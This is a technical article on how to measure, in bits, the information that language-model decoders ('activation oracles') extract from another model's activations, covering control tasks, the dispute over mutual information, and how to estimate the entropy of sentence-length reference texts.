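# Description-length and usable-information measures for probes that generate text

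## How a language model can serve as a probe, and how prediction is measured in bits

A probe is a model that researchers train to read information out of another model's internal activations, the vectors of numbers that the other model computes between its input and output. The first probes were small classifiers that chose from a short list of labels. Researchers measured how well they predicted the right label, at first in percentages and later in bits. Since 2024, several groups have used a large language model as the probe instead. It takes in the vectors and writes sentences about them, for example about the persona the other model has adopted or the word it is avoiding. A language model used this way has several names, including verbalizer, activation oracle and, most plainly, *decoder*. Measures that suited small classifiers have to be adapted for a decoder, which has billions of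 parameters, a good deal of world knowledge and no fixed list of answers.

### From a classifier to a language model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each token. A stack of layers then updates these vectors, mixing in information from earlier tokens, and the last layer yields probabilities for the next token. The *target model* is the model under study, and an *activation* is the vector it computes at one layer and one token position.

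Take the word "light" in "she turned off the light" and in "they light the fire". The target model starts from the same embedding both times, but a few layers later the activations differ, because the preceding words differ. To find out whether those activations carry the part of speech, a researcher collects them for a few thousand words that a linguist has already tagged, and fits a classifier. In its simplest form, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, call a linear probe, the classifier computes

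$$\hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

where $h$ is the activation, $W$ and $b$ are numbers that training adjusts, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities for noun, verb and so on. If the classifier tags new words correctly, then the part of speech is decodable from the activation. That does not show that the target model makes any use of it. Nor does it rule out that a powerful enough probe worked out the answer by itself, a worry that long divided researchers over whether probes should be strong or simple.

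A classifier can only choose among the classes that its designer listed. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) points out that this is a problem when there are very many classes or when nobody knows them in advance. A language model has no such list. It also computes on vectors at every layer, so a researcher can replace one of its vectors with a vector from somewhere else.

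Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, do it as follows. They run the target model on a text, say a film review, and save the activations from one layer. They then write a prompt for the decoder that contains the layer number, one placeholder token for each saved activation, and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" As the decoder processes this prompt, they alter its vector at each placeholder just after its second layer:

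$$h' = h + \lVert h\rVert \, \frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

Here $h$ is the decoder's vector at the placeholder and $v$ is the activation from the target model. The added part takes its direction from $v$ and its length from $h$, so activations from any layer are added at the same relative strength. The decoder never receives the review itself. Its remaining layers process the altered vectors together with the question, and it writes its answer one token at a time.

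Other groups overwrite the placeholder's vector instead of adding to it. Karvonen and colleagues tried this and saw activations grow too large during training. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues report in *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) that, on one eight-billion-parameter model, every run that replaced the embedding did significantly worse than runs that added to it, though they made no formal comparison.

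### Patching, fine-tuning and reconstruction

The easiest decoder to set up is a language model with no extra training. Ghandeharioun and colleagues copy an activation into the position of X in a prompt such as "The capital of X is" and check whether the continuation names the right city. *SelfIE* (Chen, Vondrick and Mao, 2024) puts the activation before a request like "Please repeat the previous message". Researchers call this approach patching. Its output can be erratic because an ordinary language model was not trained with middle-layer activations in these positions.

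Supervised fine-tuning can teach a language model to answer questions about activations. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2026) give the target model a prompt like "Imagine you are a pirate. What color is the sky?", capture its activations, and pair them with the question "How will the assistant speak?" and the answer "Like a pirate". They then train a copy of the target model on 16,732 such examples to give the answer a high probability. Karvonen and colleagues built on the 2024 version of *LatentQA*, adding yes-or-no classification questions and the task of predicting the tokens just before or after the activations. They trained on the resulting set of about a million examples with LoRA, which keeps the model's original weights fixed and trains only small low-rank additions to them.

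Reconstruction needs no correct answers in its main phase. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), the decoder describes an activation, and a second model, the reconstructor, predicts the activation from the description alone. Reinforcement learning rewards descriptions that bring the prediction close to the original. Both models start with a round of supervised training on text summaries, because without it the decoder's descriptions were nonsense.

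### Counting in bits

Suppose that the question is "What part of speech is this word?" and that there are four possible answers. In an invented language half of all words are nouns, a quarter verbs, an eighth adjectives and an eighth adverbs. Anyone who wants to transmit the tags for a long list of words can use the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111. Nouns then cost one bit, verbs two, and adjectives and adverbs three, which averages 1.75 bits a word. No code can do better on average. This minimum is the *entropy* of the answer,

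$$H(T) = -\sum_t p(t)\log_2 p(t)$$

and the length of each codeword is minus the logarithm of that answer's probability.

The same arithmetic scores a predictor. If it gave probability $q$ to the answer that occurred, its *log loss* is $-\log_2 q$, the number of bits needed to send that answer with a code that matches the predictor's probabilities. A probability of one half gives a log loss of one bit, and 1/64 gives six, so confident mistakes lead to high loss. Codewords with a whole number of bits match only probabilities that are powers of one half, like these, but arithmetic coding avoids this limit by encoding a whole sequence together. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) puts the encoded length at no more than two bits above the log loss of the entire sequence. Language models are trained to minimize log loss, so, as *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) observes,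 training one is the same as training a compressor.

Averaged over the true frequencies, log loss becomes *cross-entropy*, and it splits into two parts:

$$H(p,q) = H(p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\Vert\,q)$$

The entropy is the lowest average number of bits per word that any predictor can achieve. The other term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average number of extra bits that result from using the wrong probabilities. In the invented language, a predictor that gives every answer a probability of one quarter needs two bits per word, a quarter of a bit more than the entropy.

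Now let the activation show whether the word is a noun, and nothing else. For nouns no uncertainty remains. The other words are verbs half of the time, adjectives a quarter and adverbs a quarter, which leaves 1.5 bits. The average over both halves, 0.75 bits, is the *conditional entropy* $H(T\mid R)$, where $R$ stands for the activation. The *mutual information* is the difference,

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T\mid R) = 1.75 - 0.75 = 1 \text{ bit}$$

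which is what one evenly balanced yes-or-no answer ought to be worth. Pimentel and colleagues, in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), took this quantity to be what probing is an attempt to measure.

Nobody knows the true probabilities of the answers given an activation. A probe approximates them, as Zhu and Rudzicz put it in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020), and the approximation may be poor. For example, a decoder might give "noun" a probability of only one half when the activation shows a noun, and otherwise give each of the four answers a probability of one quarter.

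| Predictor (invented numbers) | Bits per noun | Bits per other word | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| True frequencies, no activation | 1 | 2.5 | 1.75 |
| A quarter for each answer, no activation | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Best possible use of the activation | 0 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| The imperfect decoder | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |

The imperfect decoder saves 0.25 bits compared with predicting from the true label frequencies, although the activation holds a full bit of information. The decoder fails to use the other 0.75 bits. Measured loss is therefore an upper bound on the conditional entropy, and when the entropy of the labels is known, the saving is a lower bound on the mutual information. This lower bound depends on the decoder and how much training data it had. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) treats that dependence as useful, with a codelength that also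 reflects the effort of reaching a good prediction.

Sentences need only one more step. A language model assigns a probability to each token given the tokens before it, so the cost of a text is a sum, which *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) writes for plain text and which here takes the activation $h$ and the question $c$ as extra inputs:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log_2 q(y_i \mid y_1,\dots,y_{i-1}, h, c)$$

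Say, again with invented numbers, that a decoder gives "Like", "a" and "pirate" the probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/16. The answer costs 2 + 1 + 4 = 7 bits. If the probability of "pirate" falls to 1/1024 when the activation is absent, the cost rises to 13 bits, and the activation has saved six. (Papers that use natural logarithms report nats; one nat is about 1.44 bits.)

### Where a correct answer can come from

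Those six bits were not necessarily in the activation. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the target model processes a text about someone called Alice, and the decoder correctly names her country of origin. The target model's own layers may have added the country to the activation. If so, the decoder has brought out *privileged information*, which is something about the target model that its activations reveal and that the decoder could not get from the input text alone. But the activation may have held little more than Alice's name, and the decoder, which is also a language model, may have supplied the country from its own knowledge of her.

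A more thorough version of this is *text inversion*, in which the decoder in effect reconstructs the input text from the activations and answers from the reconstruction. This text does come from the activations, but anyone who has the input could answer equally well without the activations.

The decoder's own knowledge can also determine how a sentence continues. Chen and colleagues describe an activation that their method renders as "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction". The activation may have encoded only the mountain, and the decoder may have added the tourism because sentences about Everest often continue that way. They therefore score each token by its probability with the activation minus its probability without it, given the same preceding words. This removes whatever the decoder would have written anyway, but it cannot remove knowledge that the decoder recalls in response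 to the activation. Once the activation has conveyed the name Alice, the right country becomes more probable, and the six bits for "pirate" could have the same explanation. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that, in patching generally, the computation after the patch can add information that the activation never stored, although cutting the vector off from its original prompt does guarantee that nothing more leaks in from there.

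A decoder trained on questions about activations can also be right just because it has learned which answers tend to follow which questions. Bauer and colleagues found that oracles built on Qwen models often answer "No" to yes-or-no questions, whatever the question is. An oracle with this habit will often be right when the correct answer is "No", whether the habit comes from fine-tuning or from the original model. Pan and colleagues had to prevent a different shortcut. Their decoder could read the words "you are a pirate" almost directly from the activations at those words, so for part of the training they hid those activations and left only the ones that came after. Training can also make a decoder worse at answering. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026) describes oracles that stopped naming a concept that a linear probe could still find inside them.

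### Predicting a text and writing one

When Pan and colleagues train their decoder, they already have the answer "Like a pirate", which serves as a *reference text*. To compute the log loss, they feed this text to the decoder and record the probability of each token, so the decoder doesn't write anything. In use there is no reference text, and the decoder produces *generated text*, in their case by choosing the most probable token at every step. How well a decoder predicts a reference text is a separate question from how much its generated text conveys.

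A single decoder's written answers and its probabilities can give very different results. On a test of whether a model's reasoning was sycophantic, Bauer and colleagues found that the original activation oracle's written answers were right 50 percent of the time, no better than chance. But when they ranked the cases by the gap between the oracle's scores for "Yes" and "No", a randomly picked sycophantic case ranked above a randomly picked non-sycophantic one 83 percent of the time. The probabilities contained information that was lost when the oracle picked a word, so the written answers alone would have suggested that it could not do the task.

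With natural language autoencoders, the second question is often the only one we can ask, because no one has written the correct description of an arbitrary activation. We can still give the generated text to a *reader*, a separate model that sees nothing else, and test what it can infer. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) does this, and separately checks each claim in the text against the original source. In one source, Jonn Hart is a stage name and the man's real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The generated text contains the phrase "actual full name" and gives Kristopher Ellis, among other names. A reader would correctly infer that the passage is about somebody's real name, but would get the name wrong.

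Bits measure how much a reader can infer from a decoder's output, whether or not that output is true. If a decoder wrote "verb" for every noun and "noun" for every verb, all of its labels would be wrong, but a reader who knew about the swap could still sort the words perfectly.

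## The dispute over strong and simple probes when probes output labels

By 2019, classifiers trained on activations had reached high accuracy on parts of speech, syntax and many other linguistic properties, but researchers had not agreed on how to choose the classifier. Some used linear probes to find information that is easy to extract. Others used multilayer perceptrons, which are small neural networks with one or more hidden layers, because a model might store a property in a form that no linear probe can read.

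Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, ask whether a probe's high accuracy shows that the activations encode the property or only that the probe learned the task from its training labels. In a companion blog post, *Designing and Interpreting Probes* (2019), Hewitt points out that anyone can train a neural network to label a camera's images, but nobody concludes that the camera has learned to classify them.

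### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang addressed this by giving the probe a second task that the target model could not have learned. Their target model was ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018, and their text came from the Penn Treebank, a corpus of English with 45 part-of-speech tags. For each distinct word, they drew one of the 45 tags at random and assigned it to every occurrence of that word, so "light" might be tagged as a preposition everywhere. They called this a *control task*. ELMo's activations cannot contain the random assignments, so the probe has to identify the word and memorize its tag. It can do this only for words in its training data, and has to guess the tags of other words.

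*Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real grammar task minus its accuracy on the control task, which uses random labels. High selectivity suggests that the probe's success comes more from the activations than from its own capacity to memorize.

Their other task was to predict dependency edges, which means finding the word that each word depends on grammatically. A subject, for example, depends on its verb. The number of possible answers grows with the sentence's length, so random tags would not work. Instead, they randomly assigned each distinct word one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. The simplest probe for this task was bilinear, the counterpart of a linear probe for pairs of words.

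| Task and probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech, one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech, one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Dependency edges, bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependency edges, one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
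| Dependency edges, two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

On part of speech, the large hidden layer raised accuracy by a tenth of a point but lowered selectivity by more than 21 points. On dependency edges, the perceptrons were clearly more accurate than the bilinear probe, but the one with a single hidden layer did slightly better on the random rules than on real grammar. Hewitt and Liang concluded that a bilinear function misses some of the syntax in ELMo, and that a perceptron may sometimes be the right choice if researchers constrain it. The most popular constraint was dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. It barely changed the perceptrons' selectivity but raised the bilinear probe's to 16.7.

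Selectivity also changed the comparison between layers. A linear probe tagged words slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second, 97.2 percent against 96.6, as earlier studies had also found. But its selectivity was lower on the first layer, 26.0 against 31.4. The first layer is closer to the input, so it may be easier for a probe to identify the word there, and the word alone is a strong clue to its part of speech. The first layer's higher accuracy might come from easier word identification and not from a better representation of grammar, but the experiment did not settle which explanation is right.

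Hewitt and Liang found a hint of the same problem in the probes' errors. The perceptron often tagged "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, while the linear probe made this mistake less often. They suspected that the perceptron had detected the plural ending and the proper name separately and then combined them. If so, ELMo itself may never have combined them. They compared a probe to a craftsperson, whose results depend on skill as well as materials.

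### Why mutual information favors the strongest probe

Pimentel and colleagues took the opposite view in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. They argued that if probing aims to estimate the mutual information between a label $T$ and an activation $R$, researchers should always use the probe that predicts best, however complex it is.

The argument applies the split of cross-entropy to labels given activations. If $p$ stands for the true probabilities and $q$ for the probe's, the probe's average log loss is

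$$H_q(T\mid R) = H(T\mid R) + \mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\Vert\,q)\right]$$

The divergence is never negative, so

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T\mid R) \;\ge\; H(T) - H_q(T\mid R)$$

For English, Pimentel and colleagues estimated the entropy of the part-of-speech tags at 3.61 bits. Their best probe on BERT, a transformer language model whose activations draw on the words to both sides, had a loss of 0.23 bits on test data. By this estimate, the activations carry at least 3.38 bits about the tag. A hypothetical simpler probe with a loss of 0.5 bits would give a lower bound of 3.11 bits, which is also true but further from the real value, so a better probe can only tighten the bound. "Learning the task" here means bringing $q$ close to $p$, which an accurate estimate requires, so they called Hewitt and Liang's question a false dichotomy.

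They also criticized control tasks directly. "Love" is a noun in some sentences and a verb in others, but in a control task it always has the same label, so the task lacks the ambiguity that makes context useful. The ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table that returns each word's label from the training set and guesses the most common label for new words. Selectivity therefore penalizes probes for memorizing well, although memorization, such as learning vocabulary, is a large part of knowing a language.

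### No more information than the sentence

Their next result undermined the whole enterprise, including their own version of it. The data-processing inequality is a standard theorem that no computation on a variable can increase the information it carries about something else. BERT computes its activations from a sentence $S$, so they cannot tell us more about a label than the sentence does:

$$I(T;S) \ge I(T;\mathrm{BERT}(S))$$

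If two different sentences never produce the same activations, the computation has an inverse, which recovers the sentence from its activations. Applying the inequality to this inverse gives $I(T;\mathrm{BERT}(S)) \ge I(T;S)$, so the two quantities are equal.

Pimentel and colleagues defended the assumption by arguing that an exact coincidence between vectors of real numbers is infinitely unlikely. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, later proved a version of it for decoder-only transformers, which predict each token from the ones before it. If the initial weights are random and training takes a finite number of gradient steps, the probability that two different prompts give the same activation at the last token is zero. The theorem assumes smooth activation functions and can fail if the numbers are rounded. It does not cover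 BERT, which has a different architecture. In billions of comparisons on six language models, Nikolaou and colleagues found no two prompts that gave the same activation. They also gave an algorithm that recovers the exact input from one layer's activations at every position. Recovering it from the last activation alone is possible in principle, but they left an efficient method for future work.

We therefore know, before training any probe, that BERT's activations hold as much information about part of speech as the sentence does. The same is true of any other encoding that loses no information, even one that gives every sentence its own serial number. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) point out in *Conditional probing* that an encrypted document has the same mutual information with its topic as the readable version, because mutual information does not depend on how much computation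 decryption takes. Pimentel and colleagues accepted this consequence and called the search for syntax in such activations "nonsensical" under their definition.

### The gains over simpler embeddings

They still wanted a baseline, and proposed *control functions* in place of control tasks. A control task changes the labels. A control function $c$ changes the probe's input, for instance by replacing each activation with a fixed vector for the word, so that the context disappears. The *gain* is the information lost in this replacement:

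$$\mathcal{G} = I(T;R) - I(T;c(R)) = H(T\mid c(R)) - H(T\mid R)$$

The entropy of the labels cancels out, and researchers can estimate what remains by training one probe on each kind of input and subtracting one probe's loss from the other's. Pimentel and colleagues did this for a multilingual BERT in eleven languages. One control used fastText, a set of pretrained word vectors that ignore context. The other, a "one-hot" control, gave each word an arbitrary vector that the probe learned during training. For every estimate, they trained 50 perceptrons of different shapes and kept the one with the lowest validation loss.

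On part of speech, BERT improved on fastText in only five of the eleven languages. The gain was 0.16 bits in English, or 4.4 percent of the entropy of the tags, and the largest was 0.27 bits, in Korean. In Turkish, BERT did worse than fastText by 0.13 bits. BERT gained between 7 and 31 percent over the one-hot vectors. On dependency labels, where the probe receives a pair of linked words and names the relation between them, BERT beat fastText in every language, but the largest gain was 12 percent, in English.

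The true gain cannot be negative, because the control function only removes information. The Turkish figure is negative because the probe on BERT fell further short of the best possible prediction than the probe on fastText did. Each loss is an upper bound on a conditional entropy, but the difference between the two losses can be above or below the true gain. Any comparison between a probe and a baseline has this weakness if the two learn their tasks unequally well.

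Perfect probes would remove the error, but the gain would then equal the information that a sentence gives about a word's tag beyond the word itself. That quantity is a property of the language, such as Turkish or English. It would be the same for any model that satisfies the uniqueness assumption, so measuring it would not reveal anything specific to BERT.

### Ease of extraction

The usual reply is that researchers probe to learn whether the model has made information easier to extract, not whether the information survives somewhere in the activations. Hewitt and colleagues started from the same inequality as Pimentel's group and concluded that estimating mutual information is not the goal of probing. They preferred V-information, which counts only the information that a chosen class of predictors can use. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, the paper by Pimentel's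 group, acknowledges this reading but objects that "ease" had no rigorous definition and urges others to supply one.

*Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020) showed, using linear probes with weights kept small, that choosing the simplest probe does not ensure a meaningful comparison between representations. In Basque, Finnish and Turkish, one-hot and fastText vectors gave better part-of-speech accuracy than BERT at every level of complexity. The task hardly needs context, so this result does not show that an arbitrary vector for each word contains more grammar than BERT does. A dictionary made from the training labels gets 86 percent of English words right. The paper recommends plotting accuracy against complexity for a range of probes and choosing harder tasks. On full dependency parsing, where the probe has to recover the structure of the entire sentence, BERT was well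 ahead of fastText in four of the five languages. The exception was Marathi, which had very little training data.

Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, revised the original argument in another way. That argument had required the probe to match the true probabilities after a finite amount of training, which they now considered unrealistic. They instead measured how much a learner gains from the activations after seeing a given number of examples. By this measure, processing can add information, so BERT can be more informative than the raw sentence. But with few examples, learners overfitted and predicted dependency labels worse from BERT's activations than from label frequencies alone. Voita and Titov's codelength was another compromise between strong and simple probes.

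### Zhu and Rudzicz's comparison

Zhu and Rudzicz defended Hewitt and Liang's question in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, using Pimentel's own equation in a different order:

$$H_q(T\mid R) = H(T) - I(T;R) + \mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\Vert\,q)\right]$$

A probe can reach a low loss because the activations contain a lot of information about the labels or because the probe has learned the task well. The advice to use the best probe still holds for probes trained on the same activations, since the mutual information is fixed and the probe with the lower loss gives the better estimate of it. But when researchers compare two layers or two models, the difference in loss may come from the information in the activations or from how well each probe learned the task.

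They then compared the two kinds of control in bits. Subtracting the loss on the real task from the loss on the control task gives the mutual information plus a constant and an error, which is the difference between the probe's divergence on the real task and its divergence on the control task. The estimated gain from a control function has an error of the same form. They concluded that, if the randomization is perfect, the two criteria differ only by terms that do not affect the choice of probe.

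The derivation assumes that the random labels are independent of the activations. In Hewitt and Liang's design they are dependent, because each word determines its label and can be recovered from its activation. The conclusion still holds when choosing among probes for one set of activations, since the extra term this dependence adds is the same for every probe.

The experimental support for treating the two criteria as equivalent is weaker than the theoretical support. Zhu and Rudzicz trained probes with more than 10,000 settings on part of speech in English, French and Spanish, and ranked them once by selectivity, measured in accuracy, and once by gain, measured in bits. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish. They considered this high agreement because it was on a par with the correlations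 between the accuracy and loss versions of a single criterion, but those were only 0.06 to 0.18. Belinkov (2021) nevertheless reports in *Probing Classifiers*, a survey of the field, that the criteria are almost equivalent in both theory and practice.

### What depends on a short list of labels

Control tasks need a set of answers to draw from at random, and inputs that recur so that the probe can memorize them. Tagging words meets both conditions. If the input is a whole paragraph and the answer is a sentence about it, the paragraph will rarely appear again in the test data, so a decoder that has memorized a random answer for that paragraph will rarely be able to use it. Belinkov notes that control tasks suit properties of words and that it is less clear how to apply them even to labels for whole sentences. Selectivity is also computed from accuracy, which assumes that each question has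 one correct answer in one form, whereas "like a pirate" and "in pirate slang" may be equally good descriptions.

A large number of labels can make selectivity hard to interpret even when the inputs are single words. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, ran control tasks on 25 language models, the largest with eight billion parameters, and again found that linear probes were more selective than perceptrons. For inflection, such as plural or past tense, selectivity was between 0.4 and 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect accuracy. For the dictionary form of a word, such as "walk" for "walked", it was close to zero. Li and Subramani attributed the high accuracy on dictionary forms mostly to surface correlations, but added that this task has far more possible answers, which could explain part of the gap. The task also differs little from its control, because a table mapping words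 to labels solves most of both.

Computing the lower bound on mutual information requires the entropy of the labels. With 16 tags and about 200,000 English words, Pimentel and colleagues could estimate it by counting. They warn that counting underestimates entropy when the data are sparse. Collections of descriptions are sparse in this sense, because most sentences in them occur only once. The advice to use the strongest probe also assumes that some probe can come close to the true probabilities, which is plausible for 16 tags but much less plausible for every sentence a decoder might write.

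The inequalities do not depend on the number of possible answers. A decoder's loss on a reference text is still an upper bound on the conditional entropy of that text. Activations still cannot hold more information about the text than the target model's full input does. This is true even if the text describes the target model's own behavior, because an observer with unlimited computation and a copy of the model could run the copy on the input. Mutual information therefore cannot distinguish privileged information from what a decoder could obtain by text inversion.

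## Measuring conditional entropy when the target is a sentence

Researchers need the entropy of the reference texts to turn a decoder's loss on those texts into an amount of information. They could calculate entropy for part-of-speech tags by counting the tags, but counting does not work for sentences.

### The log loss of a reference text

The log loss of a reference text is the sum of the log losses of its tokens, as in the pirate example, plus the log loss of an end-of-text marker. Without the marker, the probabilities of all possible texts would add up to more than one, and no uniquely decodable code could give every text a length equal to its log loss.

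Pimentel, McCarthy and colleagues (2019), in *Meaning to Form*, scored strings this way well before activation decoders existed, to measure how much a word's meaning reveals about its sound. One recurrent language model predicted the sounds of a word one at a time, and another did the same starting from a vector that represented the word's meaning. The vector lowered the loss by a statistically significant amount in 87 of 106 languages.

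Suppose a target model is hiding a word, and the reference text is "The word is moon". The probabilities in this table are invented.

| Token | With activation | Bits | Without activation | Bits | Bits saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 1/8 | 3 | 1/2 | 1 | −2 |
| word | 1/4 | 2 | 1/4 | 2 | 0 |
| is | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| moon | 1/8 | 3 | 1/4096 | 12 | 9 |
| end marker | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
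| Whole text | 1/1024 | 10 | 1/131,072 | 17 | 7 |

With the activation, "moon" takes nine fewer bits to encode but "The" takes two more, because the activation shifts the decoder's probability from "The" to "Moon" as the first word. Savings on single tokens are hard to interpret, since a token's code length depends on the tokens before it. If the text were "something in the night sky, the moon", much of the saving would fall on "night" and "sky", and "moon" would take few bits with or without the activation.

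### Two unknown entropies

Let $Y$ be the reference text and $R$ the activation. Every predictor below also receives the question, which the formulas omit. We still need $H(Y)$, the entropy of the reference texts when the activation is unknown. If 10,000 descriptions are all different, estimating it by counting gives $\log_2 10{,}000$, or 13.3 bits, regardless of their length.

McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved that, whatever the method, a lower bound on entropy that is reliable for every distribution can grow no faster than the logarithm of the number of samples, $N$. If the samples contain no repeats, there might be infinitely many possible texts or only some multiple of $N^2$, because $N$ draws from that many would rarely repeat either. For mutual information, they put the limit at $2\ln N+5$ nats, which is about 34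 bits for 10,000 pairs.

Upper bounds are much easier, because the loss of any model on new samples provides one. The usual solution is to train a second model, the baseline $q_0$, to predict the reference text without the activation, and to subtract the loss of the decoder $q_1$ from its loss:

$$\hat I = H_{q_0}(Y)-H_{q_1}(Y\mid R) = I(Y;R)+D_0-D_1$$

Here $D_0$ is the baseline's average divergence from the true probabilities, and $D_1$ is the decoder's. In *L²M*, Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues (2025) used this estimator to measure how much the first half of a passage reveals about the second, and noted that the result is no longer a bound. A poor baseline makes the activation look more informative than it is, and a poor decoder makes it look less informative.

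| Case (invented numbers) | Baseline loss | Decoder loss | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models perfect | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| Poor baseline | 46 | 31 | 15 |
| Poor decoder | 41 | 36 | 5 |
| Very poor decoder | 41 | 43 | −2 |
| Both equally poor | 46 | 36 | 10 |

The last row gives the right answer by luck. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* derives bounds for its comparisons with simpler embeddings. The same bounds apply here, so the true value is at least $\hat I-D_0$ and at most $\hat I+D_1$. Although $D_0$ and $D_1$ are unknown, the bounds show why a researcher who wants to avoid overstating the information in an activation should work at least as hard on the baseline as on the decoder.

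The estimator can be accurate in practice. On artificial data with a true mutual information of 106.3 nats, McAllester and Stratos obtained 104.2, while six methods designed to give lower bounds produced values from 4.9 to 62.0. For translated English-German sentence pairs, their estimate was 54.7 bits. By their theorem, a guaranteed lower bound that high would require at least 14 million pairs. When they shuffled the pairs, which makes the true value zero, the estimate was −2.6 bits, the same kind of error as BERT's negative gain in Turkish. Pairing reference texts with activations from other examples would be a similar check on a decoder, although the error on shuffled pairs may differ from the error on real ones.

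The baseline is often harder to model correctly. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) describes a hypothetical language model that assigns a higher probability to "The MD5 hash of 'powerlaw' is" followed by the hash, a random-looking string, than to the hash alone. The estimated information between the introduction and the hash would then exceed the number of bits needed to encode the introduction, which is impossible. Chen and Mayné i Comas's group had a milder form of the problem. Their models assigned probabilities as if every passage were the start of a text, so the group had to correct the baseline probabilities of passages that began mid-sentence.

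Woodrow and Piech (*PromptNCE*, 2026) prompted language models to estimate the probability of a response with and without its context, and found that the estimate without context was the main obstacle on two of three datasets. In one of these, people who saw the word "shove" responded with "push" 94 percent of the time, while "push" made up 0.05 percent of responses to all words. A language model can guess the 94 percent figure from its knowledge of English, but the 0.05 percent figure also depends on which words the experimenters chose to show.

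Removing activations from a decoder that was always trained with them may give a poor baseline. The prompt is then unlike any in its training data, so the loss may rise for that reason alone, which inflates the estimate of the information the activations provide. Training a baseline without activations on the same questions and reference texts avoids this error.

### When paraphrases cancel

"Like a pirate" and "in pirate slang" have the same meaning, but log loss charges the decoder for predicting which of them the annotator wrote. With perfect predictors, this charge disappears from the difference. Each text expresses one meaning $M$ in one wording $W$, so knowing the text is the same as knowing both. By the chain rule for entropy,

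$$H(Y)=H(M)+H(W\mid M)$$

$$H(Y\mid R)=H(M\mid R)+H(W\mid M,R)$$

If the wording is independent of the activation once the meaning is fixed, then $H(W\mid M,R)=H(W\mid M)$. Subtracting the second line from the first leaves

$$I(Y;R)=H(M)-H(M\mid R)=I(M;R)$$

For instance, if every meaning can be expressed in eight equally common ways, both entropies rise by three bits and their difference stays the same. This is a textbook argument applied to decoders, not a published result about them. *A Mathematical Theory of Semantic Communication* (2024) develops a related theory in which the entropy over classes of synonymous expressions never exceeds the ordinary entropy.

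The independence condition can fail. If a language model wrote the reference texts after reading the target model's input, it may have described formal inputs in formal language. The activation then carries information about the wording, and the mutual information includes it. *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem in estimating how much one peer review of a paper reveals about another. Two reviews can predict each other through shared style without agreeing on anything about the paper, so the method uses a language model to rephrase and summarize every review before scoring it.

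Even when the condition holds, the cancellation requires both models to predict wording equally well. The divergences split in the same way as the entropies, into a part for meaning and a part for wording:

$$\hat I = I(M;R)+(D_0^{M}-D_1^{M})+(D_0^{W}-D_1^{W})$$

Suppose a fine-tuned decoder has learned that the annotators nearly always begin with "The assistant will", and uses only 2 extra bits per text on wording, while a baseline without fine-tuning uses 12. If the two models predict meaning equally well, the estimate is 10 bits too high. The estimate would be 10 bits even if the activations were random noise. In the moon example the estimate is too low, because the decoder's tendency to give one-word answers adds two bits to its code length. Training both models on the same reference texts reduces their wording errors but does not guarantee that those errors are equal.

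### Length and answer format

The same result can look very different in bits per text and bits per token. If an activation saves nine bits on a five-token answer, it saves 1.8 bits per token. If the annotator had written a 45-token explanation instead, and the extra tokens took the same number of bits to encode with and without the activation, the saving would be only 0.2 bits per token, though the total would still be nine bits.

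There are also two ways to average over texts. Suppose one text has 5 tokens and a saving of 10 bits, and another has 45 tokens and no saving. Dividing the total bits saved by the total tokens gives 0.2 bits per token, but averaging the two texts' rates gives 1. A paper that reports "bits per token" therefore needs to state which average it uses. Models from different families also split the same text into different numbers of tokens, so their per-token losses are not comparable. Reporting total bits per text avoids these problems, but long texts can dominate the average, and readers need to know how long the texts were.

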